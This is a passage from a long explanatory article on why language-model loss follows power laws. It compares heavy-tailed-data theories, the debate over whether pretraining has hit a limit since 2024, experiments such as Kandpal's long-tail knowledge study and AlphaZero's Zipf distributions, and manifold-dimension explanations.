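- Training learns direction k in a time proportional to k^b, so after time t it has learned about t^(1/b) directions, and the loss falls as t^(−(a−1)/b).
- D examples reveal about D directions, so the loss falls as D^(−(a−1)).

These formulas hold unless the contributions fall very steeply, which Bordelon and colleagues say is rare in natural data. If a and b both equal 1 + α, the exponents for parameters, training time and compute all match those of the quantization model. The compute exponent, (a − 1)/(1 + b), is then α/(2 + α).

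For a fixed dataset, the exponent is α in the spectral version but α/(1+α) in the quantization model. With α = 0.5, a tenfold larger dataset leaves 32% of the excess loss in the spectral version and 46% in the quantization model. The exponents differ because most texts contain no example of a particular rare quantum, so a developer has to collect many texts to find one. But every photograph has some value along every direction, so each photograph supplies one equation, and D equations are enough to solve for D unknowns.

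The disagreement disappears when a model trains on each example only once, as large language models mostly do. Bordelon and colleagues find that only model size and training time then limit the loss. More text also means more training steps, so both theories give an exponent of α/(1+α) for the amount of text.

Researchers can use the spectral theory to predict the slope from measurements of a and b. Bordelon and colleagues did this for a network that classified images as living things or objects. They measured b as about 2.0 and a − 1 as about 0.15, which gives a predicted compute exponent of 0.15/3 = 0.05. The prediction was accurate when the network's features were fixed. Ordinary training, which lets the features change as the network learns, produced substantially different exponents and could lower the loss faster.

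That result weakens the strongest form of the data view, in which the data alone fixes the exponent. The data can supply the power law in these models, but the exponent depends on the spectrum the network works with, which the architecture and what the network has learned also affect. Even Maloney and colleagues' simple nonlinear step slightly lowered α, and they conjectured that better architectures preserve more of the power law in the data. The optimiser can also change the exponent. According to *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026), accelerated training methods designed for power-law spectra provably achieve better exponents.

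### What each derivation assumes

All three derivations start by assuming a power law. They show that a heavy tail is enough to produce a power law in the loss, given the other assumptions in the table.

| Derivation | Assumptions about the data | Assumptions about the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising learner | An endless list of separate items; independent draws; power-law frequencies | Unlimited memory; one example is enough; no generalisation |
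| Quantization model | Separate quanta with power-law frequencies; one quantum per prediction; the same saving from each | Learns common quanta first; each takes the same number of parameters and examples |
| Spectral version | Power laws in both the variances and the contributions to the answer | Fixed features; adjusts only how to combine them; minimises squared error |

Some of these assumptions can fail without much effect. Michaud and colleagues repeated their calculation for a model that initially predicts tokens only from their overall frequencies, so that rare tokens have a higher loss before it learns to predict them. The loss gained a logarithmic factor, which bends the curve slightly but matters less as n grows. When they instead assumed that learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the correct token by a fixed amount, the power law was unchanged.

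Other changes keep the straight line but alter its slope. Suppose rarer quanta are more complicated, and the number of parameters a quantum needs grows as the square root of its rank. The 10,000th quantum would then need ten times as many parameters as the 100th. The total number of parameters needed to hold n quanta would grow as n^1.5, and with α = 0.5 the parameter exponent would drop from 0.50 to 0.33. To work out the frequencies of the quanta from the loss curve, we would also need to know how many parameters each quantum takes.

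The slope also depends on the assumption that a model learns each quantum, or skill, all at once. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) instead assumes that a network learns each skill gradually, by approximating a function more and more finely. If the network learns each skill quickly, the number of skills it has learned determines the loss, and the exponents of the quantization model hold. If each skill takes a long time to learn, the network uses its capacity to refine the few most common skills, and their difficulty determines the exponent.

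Brill also tries to explain where the heavy tail comes from. In his model, neighbouring pieces of data that require the same behaviour join at random into clusters, and each cluster acts as a quantum. At the point where one giant cluster is about to form, the cluster sizes follow a power law with α = 1. This would make the excess loss fall as 1/N, much faster than in language models. However, Brill's N counts a network's effective degrees of freedom, and he leaves open how these relate to its parameters.

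Independence may be the hardest assumption to defend for language, because people usually need some skills before they can learn others. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's separate items with artificial data built from several layers of nested rules. Once a network learns the first hidden layer of rules, the others become easier to learn, so the error stays high and then falls in a single S-shaped drop, with no long power law. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that quanta may depend on one another in a similar way, but they consider it even riskier to assume that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

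## The view that slowdowns show a real limit

Most people who hold the limit view think the slowdowns since late 2024 show that text is running short, that costs are becoming prohibitive, or that lower loss no longer brings useful gains. The strongest case for a limit does not require the loss curve to bend, though a few of their statements suggest that it does.

### Disappointing models in 2024 and 2025

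In November 2024, several news organisations reported within days of each other that leading AI companies were gaining less than they had hoped from larger models. Siegler notes in *The AI Wall* that The Information published first, reporting that OpenAI was changing its strategy as its GPT models levelled off. On 11 November, Reuters' *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI* (2024) described "unexpected delays and challenges" in building ever-larger models. Companies were turning to techniques that make a model "think" in a more human-like way.

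*OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI* (2024) appeared in Bloomberg two days later. In September, OpenAI had finished a first round of training on a very large model, called Orion internally, which it hoped would far surpass its earlier models. Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Orion had not performed as well as the company wanted. According to NDTV's copy of the report, Google's next Gemini model was also falling short of internal expectations, and Anthropic's release of Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped. New sources of high-quality human writing were becoming hard to find, and two people partly blamed Orion's weak coding on a lack of code to train on. Modest improvements also might not justify the expense.

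This evidence came from anonymous sources and was about whether models met expectations. None of the accounts reported a model's loss, and a model can miss a coding target even when its loss falls exactly as the formula predicts. Bloomberg's sources blamed a shortage of data and high costs. That month, Amodei called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain.

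OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. According to Bell's *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*, the company started the project in mid-2023, intended the model to be GPT-5, and reportedly spent $500 million on a first training run. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for the earlier GPT-4o. Altman called GPT-4.5 "a different kind of intelligence" with "a magic to it". Bell liked its comments on his writing, which he found more natural, but reports that other users saw only a slight improvement for ten times the cost. OpenAI later withdrew the model.

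Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, cite GPT-4.5 as a good example of diminishing returns. They found gains in subjective areas such as writing and empathy but nothing substantial in mathematics or science. They also mention Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, a two-trillion-parameter model that Meta delayed and that seemed to underperform for its size.

GPT-4.5 fared worse in the comparison because OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reinforcement learning had made such models much better at mathematics and code, the subjects in which GPT-4.5 looked weakest. GPT-4.5's cool reception shows that more pretraining was a poor way to compete with reasoning models in those subjects. It doesn't show whether the model's loss fell on the scaling curve, which has to be measured.

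### A limited supply of text

Ilya Sutskever's change of position carried particular weight because he had helped start the race for scale. He co-founded OpenAI, and Bell traces the case for scaling to a 2014 paper in which Sutskever argued that a large dataset and enough compute would guarantee success. By November 2024 he had left OpenAI to co-found Safe Superintelligence. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes a Reuters passage in which he said that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He said that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that researchers were now back in an "age of wonder and discovery".

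In December 2024 he gave his reason at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. According to Bell, he told the audience that pretraining as they knew it would unquestionably end, because there is only one internet and the data is not growing.

Under the Chinchilla formula, extra parameters cannot make up for missing text. The 700-billion-parameter model in the first table uses 14 trillion tokens and has a predicted loss of 1.81. If no more text were available, even a model of unlimited size would lower the loss only to about 1.78. How soon developers run out of text depends on how much usable text exists and whether they can make more.

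Sutskever returned to the subject in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. 2ooks' *AI Scaling Limits and the Research Paradigm*, a set of notes that draws on the interview, summarises his position as a move from an age of scaling to an age of research. Progress would now require new algorithms, machine-made data and models that learn while people use them. The notes also describe uneven ability in models, which pass graduate-level tests but fail at basic reasoning. This problem goes beyond a shortage of text, because more text of the same kind might not correct it.

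The shortage argument had reached the mainstream by November 2026, when Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its latest five-yearly report. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021, but finds that it is "running into data and compute constraints" and that attention is shifting to reasoning and to the compute a model uses while answering. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, adds that the panel considers compute for the leading models too expensive and expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to drive the next phase.

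The panel expected the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continued, and did not forecast a halt. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, whose main findings jc-aiwiki reproduces, stated that "AI capability is not plateauing". The two reports are compatible because models can keep improving through reasoning and post-training while pretraining runs short of text.

### Doubts about what the loss measures

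Some critics doubted scaling before any slowdown because they thought the loss measured the wrong thing. In his March 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall", Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, argued that the measures that had improved with scale did not capture genuine understanding. He also argued that scaling laws were observations that might not hold forever. In Fortune (2025), he wrote that he "always knew it couldn't last forever" and that the field had been furious with him for saying so.

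Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a more specific argument in their essay *AI scaling myths* in June 2024, five months before the press reports. They argued that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, but users care far more about what it can do, and no comparable law predicts which abilities a larger model will gain. They also expected high-quality text to become scarce and commercial pressure to favour smaller, cheaper models. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do.

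GPT-4.5 fits this argument well because it was a much larger model, yet many users could barely detect the improvement. But the argument shows only that lower loss doesn't guarantee greater ability. If no law connects the two, the next reduction in loss might bring a valuable new skill or nothing noticeable, and a developer cannot predict which from past curves.

### How poor the returns are

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the scaling laws but objects to the resources they require for each gain in accuracy. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he starts from the compute exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured. If accuracy is one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy, or halving the loss, takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. The power is about 11 for training text and about 13 for parameters,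 and computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when its resource needs grow that steeply.

Ord thinks the usual graphs hide how little the loss falls as compute grows. Both axes are logarithmic, and in the compute graph of Kaplan and colleagues the horizontal axis covers many powers of ten while the loss changes by about half a power of ten. Better algorithms do not change the steepness of the curve. If they cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the next doubling of accuracy still takes a million times more compute than the last. Ord therefore takes the laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", and in an interview, *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, he called it "quite bad scaling".

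AI still improved quickly, which Ord attributes to companies having a lot of room to increase spending. Higher spending can produce impressive yearly progress even as each extra dollar buys less improvement. He cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grew fourfold each year while better algorithms made each unit of compute about three times as effective, for a combined growth of about twelvefold a year. At that rate, the hundredfold increase that halves the excess loss in the Chinchilla table would take a little under two years.

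Coveney and Succi published a similar argument in July 2025, comparing language models with scientific simulations. In the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity from random samples, the error falls with the square root of the amount of computation, an exponent of 0.5. Cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as much computation, which scientists already consider a lot. With an exponent of 0.1, which Coveney and Succi call generous for language models, the same improvement takes 10^10 times as many resources, and with the compute exponent of 0.05, it takes 10^20 times as many.

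Despite their paper's title, Coveney and Succi's claim is about the resources that further improvement requires. They define a wall as the point where adding resources makes results worse, and they acknowledge that models have not reached one. They consider the debate about whether models will hit a wall "a comparatively marginal one" because the exponents are already too small for scaling to be sustainable. They suggest that the exponents are small because models produce heavy-tailed fluctuations, which take much more data to estimate than bell-shaped ones. They do not test this mechanism, and it differs from the data view, which places the heavy tail in the training text.

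Both calculations treat the whole loss as error. With a floor of 1.69, no amount of compute could halve a loss of 1.94, let alone cut it tenfold. A fairer calculation uses only the excess loss, meaning the loss above that floor, which falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15 with the published Chinchilla constants. Cutting the excess tenfold would take a few million times more compute, or a few hundred thousand times more with the corrected fit. Both figures are far below 10^20, but still far beyond what any company could buy soon.

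In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) reply that scaling remains unsustainable even after accounting for the floor. The apparent exponent of the total loss equals the exponent of the excess (the loss above the floor) times the excess's share of the total, so it shrinks as the loss approaches the floor. For Chinchilla, the excess is about 13% of the loss, so the total falls only as about the 0.02 power of compute. Their arithmetic is correct, but any quantity that approaches a floor behaves this way, however efficiently the removable part shrinks. Most of the remaining loss is the floor, which no developer is trying to remove. Whether scaling is sustainable depends on the value of further reducing the excess, which an exponent alone does not measure.

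Ord also points out, in the companies' favour, that financial returns might rise much faster than accuracy, especially if AI could replace a large share of human labour or improve its own successors. The essay *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives an example about the compute a model uses to answer a query. A $100,000 query could be worth its price if it solved a research problem that a $100 query could not.

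### The data view's reply

Supporters of the data view can accept almost all these numbers and still deny that anything has gone wrong. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, gave this answer in 2025 in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. "There's not a wall here," he said. He agreed that pretraining had diminishing returns, but said these were "baked in" because each equal step in a model's intelligence requires multiplying the compute. He added that each larger run has to wait for a new data centre, which takes years to build. Reasoning, he said, advanced in months because it was a newer technique with easy improvements left.

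The size of the increase in compute also matters. Under OpenAI's naming convention, each whole number in the GPT series represents about a hundredfold increase, so the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 represents a tenfold increase. Ord estimates that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, so a tenfold increase is only a little more than half as large a jump on a logarithmic scale.

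The Chinchilla formula roughly predicts the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. If we start from the 700-billion-parameter model in the first table and divide the extra compute equally between parameters and text, the loss falls from 1.81 to 1.78 and the perplexity from 6.1 to 5.9. The excess loss falls by 29%, but the total loss falls by only 2%. Someone who expected an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would be disappointed even if training had gone perfectly.

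If this reply is right, small gains do not imply that the scaling law failed. The law may still have failed for a particular model, because a disappointing product could have a loss on the predicted curve or above it. The 2024 reports that Orion fell short of OpenAI's hopes also remain puzzling, since OpenAI could use scaling laws to forecast the model's loss. The shortfall suggests that OpenAI expected abilities the loss did not guarantee, or that it could not get the data it wanted.

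| Form of the limit view | Who put it forward | Effect of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The loss curve bends | Marcus as a possibility (March 2022); Sutskever, on one reading of "plateaued" (November 2024) | Small gains are no evidence of a bend; measured losses could be |
| Text runs short | Bloomberg's sources (November 2024); Sutskever (December 2024); the AI100 panel (November 2026) | Untouched, because the law assumes that text keeps growing |
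| Lower loss stops bringing useful ability | Marcus (March 2022); Narayanan and Kapoor (June 2024) | Untouched, because the law predicts only the loss |
| Scaling costs too much | Ord (January 2025); Coveney and Succi (July 2025); the AI100 panel (November 2026) | Conceded in part, because the reply accepts the steep costs |

The two sides largely agree about the cost curve. McGrew's "baked in" returns are the same returns that Ord calls poor. The sides disagree about whether a steep but predictable price amounts to a limit, which depends on the price of computing and the value of better models.

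### Predictions that events overtook

Marcus was too early when he claimed in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and even Ord describes the step from GPT-3 as a "very perceptible leap". Scaling continued to bring improvements for at least one more generation, although Marcus's complaint about what the loss measures did not depend on when progress would slow.

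Sutskever's forecast that pretraining will end had no deadline, so events have not refuted it, but companies have kept investing in pretraining. In 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model internally named Spud as "a new base, a new pre-train" and the product of about two years of research (quoted by Bell). The 2026 figures that Raschka cites count against Sutskever's statement that the gains had already plateaued, at least if he meant gains in the loss.

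Epoch AI described an acceleration that coincided with the rise of reasoning models. This fits a limit on pretraining better than a limit on AI as a whole, so anyone who took the 2024 reports to mean that AI in general was slowing was also mistaken.

Coveney and Succi made the boldest claim, that raising language models' reliability to scientific standards was "intractable by any reasonable measure". According to Smith, the AI100 panel had concluded by November 2026 that AI was already transforming mathematics and science. Coveney and Succi had excluded reasoning models from their analysis, and those models improved in a way that the pretraining exponents do not describe. Their narrower claim, that reaching such reliability through pretraining alone would be ruinously expensive, remains untested because developers turned to reasoning models instead.

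## Experiments that test the data explanation

According to the data explanation, the dataset determines how much more scale each further improvement requires. If so, we should be able to predict the exponent of the scaling law by measuring the dataset. Several experiments test steps in this argument, such as whether models learn common facts before rare ones, but few test whether such measurements predict the exponent.

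### Common facts before rare ones

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test on real language models. For each question in two large quiz sets, Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then compared the counts with the models' answers.

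BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, it was more than four times as accurate as a version with 560 million parameters.

Two checks count against the idea that rare facts are simply harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Those documents made up about 30% of the training text. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, but it hardly changed on those that had had few, because the first model had already got most of them wrong.

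The document counts are rough. Of the 300 matched documents the team read, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The study also measured accuracy on questions that quiz writers chose, so it cannot show how facts are distributed in text or what exponent the loss should have. Its best evidence on the tail comes from comparing five text collections. Facts that were rare in one were usually rare in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so the tail seems to be a feature of written knowledge in general and not of one dataset.

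For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending that line, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that competitive accuracy would take about a quadrillion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as BLOOM has. The line describes one family of models from 2022, so it is a poor forecast for models that train on more text. But *CoLoTa* (2025) cites two later studies that found the same weakness on rare facts with other question sets, and Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, report that it persists even though scaling has improved average performance.

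### Artificial data with a known tail

Experimenters who build their own data know the exact shape of its tail. In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) invented 400,000 people and generated their biographies from sentence templates. Each person had six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Person i appeared with a frequency proportional to (i + 1,000)^(−a), for values of a from 1.05 to 1.5. In a control dataset, everyone appeared equally often. The models had between 3.4 million and 253 million parameters.

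Their theory separates syntax, which has a fixed number of rules, from knowledge, which keeps growing. The loss due to syntax should fall roughly as 1/D, where D is the amount of text, while the loss due to knowledge should fall more slowly, as D^(−α/(1+α)), the same rate as for Hutter's memorising learner. A model should therefore learn syntax first and then facts, from most to least frequent.

The training runs followed this order. At first the loss fell equally for people mentioned often and people mentioned rarely, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the model learning sentence patterns. This is their interpretation, because they sorted the text by how often each person appeared and did not separate syntax from facts. The loss then fell for frequently mentioned people before it fell for rarely mentioned ones. Larger models learned about rarer people, while small models failed on people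 below a certain frequency, however long they trained.

The strongest evidence comes from a control dataset that differed from the heavy-tailed data only in having equal frequencies. The loss on the heavy-tailed data followed a power law in both data and model size, and a more skewed distribution gave a steeper curve. On the control dataset, the loss stayed almost flat as models grew, dropped sharply at a critical size and then flattened again. The heavy tail must therefore have produced the smooth curve.

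This confirms the direction of the effect more than its size. The theory assumes an infinite list of facts, but the experiment's list has only 400,000 people. With a = 1.2, about 30% of an infinite list's weight would lie beyond that point, so the fitted exponents need not match the theoretical ones. What the models learned also depended on more than frequency. They learned a person's field of study earlier than most other attributes because it has fewer possible values and takes less capacity to store.

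Michaud and colleagues directly compared the predicted and measured exponents on their 500 artificial subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to decide whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The k-th subtask appeared with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.4), so α was 0.4. The loss should therefore have fallen with training time at an exponent of 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45.

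One reason is that rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than the theory assumes. Learning time grew as the 0.81 power of a subtask's rarity instead of in direct proportion. That alone would raise the exponent only to about 0.35. The curve also steepens because the list ends at 500 subtasks, so the remaining loss runs out.

When Michaud and colleagues varied α, the parameter exponent was too low for small values of α and too high for large ones. The data exponent was too high for small values. They suspect that they stopped training before the networks had learned every subtask they could, because the number of subtasks the networks eventually learned grew with the data as predicted. Although these data satisfied the theory's assumptions almost perfectly, the details of training still changed the exponent by half its value.

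### Looking for quanta in a real model

Natural text does not come with a list of subtasks, so Michaud and colleagues had to infer them. They used Pythia, a family of open language models. For each token, they computed a gradient, which describes how training would adjust every parameter to improve the model's prediction of that token. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should be similar. The team grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients and treated each group as a possible quantum. Many groups matched a recognizable task, such as continuing a numbered sequence.

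If the groups are quanta, their sizes should follow a power law that matches the loss curve. The loss of the first six Pythia models fell as N^(−0.083), where N is the number of parameters. (The seventh and largest did not fit the trend, so the team left it out.) The size of the k-th group should then fall as k^(−1.08). Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the measured sizes fell as about k^(−1.24).

Michaud and colleagues call this only very rough agreement and put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more. When they checked the same method on the artificial subtasks, it gave a slope of −1.1 instead of the true −1.4, which suggests that the uncertainty could be larger.

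The expected slope is also doubtful, because the exponent 0.083 describes the whole loss rather than the excess loss. The measured −1.24 is closer to the −1.34 implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' excess-loss exponent, though that exponent comes from different models and text. Because the measurement fits both −1.08 and −1.34, it doesn't show whether quanta are distributed almost like words or have a much thinner tail.

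The team also used only tokens that the smallest model, with 19 million parameters, already predicted confidently and correctly, so the sample left out the rarest quanta. The method assigns each token to one quantum, but the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that most predictions depend on several quanta.

### Zipf's law in board games

AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, also follows scaling laws, with playing strength rising as a power of network size. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that in AlphaZero's games of Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers, the frequency of the k-th most common position fell roughly as a power of k, with exponents between 0.75 and 1.05. Every game starts from the same position and then branches, so early positions recur constantly and most later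 ones almost never do. Random players produce a similar distribution, so human habits are not needed to explain it.

In Connect Four, the networks judged common positions more accurately than rare ones. Common positions are mostly openings, which take a conventional solver far longer to work out, so ease does not explain why the networks learned them first. The error rose smoothly as positions became rarer, whereas the quantization model predicts a jump at a cut-off. Neumann and Gros think the rise was smooth because positions are not independent quanta.

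Neumann and Gros also changed the tail directly, by adjusting how often the program plays moves other than the one it ranks highest. With fewer such moves, it repeats popular games more often and the tail of rare positions becomes steeper. The exponent relating strength to network size also changed, even in a range where the program was just as likely to play the best move. The quantization model predicts a straight-line relation between this exponent and the tail's exponent, but they found a curved one. They made the adjustment only in the games used to measure strength, after the networks had finished training, so the experiment does not test how the tail affects learning.

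More surprisingly, playing strength in Oware and checkers rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Players of both games remove pieces from the board, so many games end in one of a few nearly empty positions, which become some of the most common in the data. In Oware, they make up more than 80% of the positions ranked after about 160th in frequency. Larger networks evaluated these endings more accurately and openings less accurately. The gain in endings doesn't make up for the loss in openings, because the program's search can handle a simple ending without much help from the network.

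The quantization model explains why a larger network would learn the endings, but not why it would forget the openings. During training, the largest Oware network's average error fell, but its judgement of openings improved and then got worse. Neumann and Gros suggest that the network forgets openings because the correct judgement of them keeps changing as the program gets stronger, and retains endings because a nearly finished game has a fixed outcome. They have not confirmed this, and removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem. The case still shows that a heavy tail does not guarantee that larger networks will be more useful.

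### Predicting the exponent from text

The strongest test is *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, which uses two measurements of a text to calculate a scaling exponent for the amount of training data.

The first measurement is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. In counts of token pairs n places apart, the strength of this link fell as n^(−β). The second is how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Given the previous n tokens, this uncertainty falls towards its minimum as n^(−γ).

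The exponent follows in three steps:

1. With D training tokens, random variation in the pair counts is about 1/√D. A model can detect a link over n tokens only if n^(−β) is larger than this, so it can use a context of up to about D^(1/(2β)) tokens.
2. If the model makes good use of that context, its remaining excess loss comes from the more distant tokens it cannot use. Putting n = D^(1/(2β)) into n^(−γ) gives D^(−γ/(2β)).
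3. The predicted exponent is therefore γ/(2β).

The team tested this on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so ten times as much text should make the usable context 3.7 times as long and reduce the excess loss to 65% of its previous value. For WikiText, γ is 0.265 and β is 0.94, so the same increase in text should reduce the excess loss to 72%.

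They then trained models from scratch on increasing amounts of each text and fitted the slope of the loss. The table gives the predicted range and the 95% intervals of the fits, starting from the smallest amounts of text.

| Dataset | Predicted exponent | First 5 points | First 8 points | First 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.149 to 0.175 |
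| WikiText | 0.116 to 0.166 | 0.132 to 0.155 | 0.147 to 0.161 | No data |

The theory correctly predicts that the loss falls faster on TinyStories, and it gets both values about right without fitting anything to the learning curves. The fitted value for TinyStories drifts down as more points are included, until it barely overlaps the prediction. The team expected some drift because a model eventually needs more context than its design allows.

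The main experiments used models built like GPT-2, with about 100 million parameters. The team also trained larger models to check that size was not the limit. The predicted slope held on both datasets for a version that encodes token positions differently. It also held for a model built like Meta's LLaMA, which the team trained only on TinyStories.

In a second test, the team examined the loss separately for each context length. If the theory is right, the curves should coincide after being rescaled using γ and β. The curves for the GPT-2-style models did, and the match became visibly worse with values of β outside the measured range. The curves for the LLaMA-style model lined up best with a β of about 0.65 instead of 0.88. With 0.65, the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, well above the slope the model showed. The two tests therefore disagree for this model, and the team does not explain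 why.

The team measured β by counting tokens, without using a model, but they had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models because nobody can count every possible context of 16 tokens. Other kinds of model, including one that looks up matching phrases, gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. For WikiText, though, the central estimate of γ rests on only three points. The estimate of β for WikiText uses only distances up to 32 tokens, because the links between tokens weaken at a different rate beyond that. The theory therefore implies that the slope could change once a model has enough text to use longer contexts.

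These experiments reached usable contexts of a few tens of tokens. Leading models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at a time, so the test covers a small part of the range that matters to developers. The slopes agree over the range tested, but the fits use the total loss without subtracting a floor, so they provide little evidence about how the excess loss behaves near the floor.

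The formula also depends on the model, which has to quickly learn to use the available context. The team confirmed that this happens for contexts of up to 12 tokens, but they expect shallow networks to fail at it and to have smaller exponents. Convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, can beat the predicted limit on some artificial data. A new architecture that did this on natural text would refute the strongest form of the data view.

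Even if the experiments succeeded completely, they would not confirm the heavy-tail explanation, because the formula does not include rare facts or word frequencies. Its power laws describe how links between tokens weaken with distance and how much context helps, so a model improves by using more distant tokens rather than by learning rarer items. The two accounts may be related, since rare patterns might also tend to be long, but the experiments do not test that.

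### Predictions and later fits

Of the experiments on natural text, only *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts an exponent from separate measurements. It does so for two datasets, and the researchers still had to choose which distances and points to fit. Bordelon and colleagues had made the same kind of prediction for an image classifier, but it held only when the network's features were fixed.

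Michaud and colleagues worked in the opposite direction with Pythia, taking the exponent from the loss curve and then looking for groups of tokens whose sizes matched it. Wildly different sizes could have counted against their theory, but the method is too imprecise to confirm it. The explanation for forgetting in Oware also came after the result, and the most obvious remedy it suggests did not work.

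With artificial data, the experimenters fixed the tail of the distribution before training. The theory correctly predicted which items models would learn first and that a more skewed distribution would give a steeper curve, but it predicted the exponent much less reliably. For natural text, Kandpal and colleagues found evidence of the same order of learning, but none of these studies measures how common different pieces of knowledge are and derives the exponent from that. The evidence that data shape the curve is therefore stronger than the evidence that a tail of rare knowledge sets its slope.

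## Explanations that do not need heavy-tailed data

A loss curve can follow a power law without a tail of rare knowledge, and researchers have proposed several explanations. In some of these, the exponent still depends on the data. In others, it depends on how a network stores information or learns, so different things would make scaling slow down.

### Approximating a smooth surface

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) treat learning as an approximation problem. They assume that a trained network maps its inputs onto a smooth surface, or manifold. The dimension of this surface, d, is the number of independent, task-relevant ways in which the inputs vary. The network divides the surface into small regions and fits a simple function in each.

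If d is 1, the surface is a curve, and the network approximates a smooth function along it with straight segments. With twice as many segments, each is half as long. The gap between a segment and the true function shrinks with the square of the length, so it falls to a quarter, and the squared error falls to a sixteenth. In d dimensions, halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions. If the number of regions is proportional to the number of parameters, N, then:

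loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

A language model's excess loss should follow the same rule, because it is also roughly proportional to the square of the error when errors are small. With d = 8, for example, 256 times as many parameters would cut the excess loss to a sixteenth.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training networks to imitate random functions with between 2 and 19 inputs. They estimated d separately by comparing the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours inside the trained network, and the estimate was close to 4 divided by the exponent. When they trained networks on sums of functions with separate inputs, the exponent depended on the largest dimension among the functions instead of the total. The theory predicts this because a network can learn each function separately. A small image classifier also matched the formula well.

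Language models did not match the predicted exponent of 4/d, where d is the dimension of the data. The exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in GPT-2. They point out that 4/d is strictly a lower bound, and that the exponent can be larger if the function being learned has a simple structure. The mismatch grows if we use the excess loss, which is the loss the theory applies to, because Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34 implies a dimension of only about 12. The measurement is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions. A single passage of text gave a dimension of about 7, so language may not have one well-defined dimension.

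On this account, a power law in model size ends when the model starts to overfit a limited dataset or when the loss reaches the floor. It could also end if the surface, like a pancake, has some thickness in other directions that only a very large model can resolve. A higher dimension d slows scaling but extends the power law to larger models, because the model size at which it ends grows exponentially with d.

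Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to the amount of data and identified four cases.

| What grows | What stays fixed | How the removable loss falls |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A small model | As 1/D |
| Width | A small dataset | As 1/width |
| Data | A model too large to be the limit | As a power of D that depends on d |
| Parameters | A dataset too large to be the limit | As a power of N that depends on d |

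The first two cases are called variance-limited. A model trained on a finite sample differs randomly from the model that unlimited data would produce, and the variance of that difference shrinks as 1/D. The exponent is therefore 1 for almost any data or architecture, and experiments with several kinds of network confirmed this. In these cases, the loss approaches the best value that the fixed resource allows rather than the true floor.

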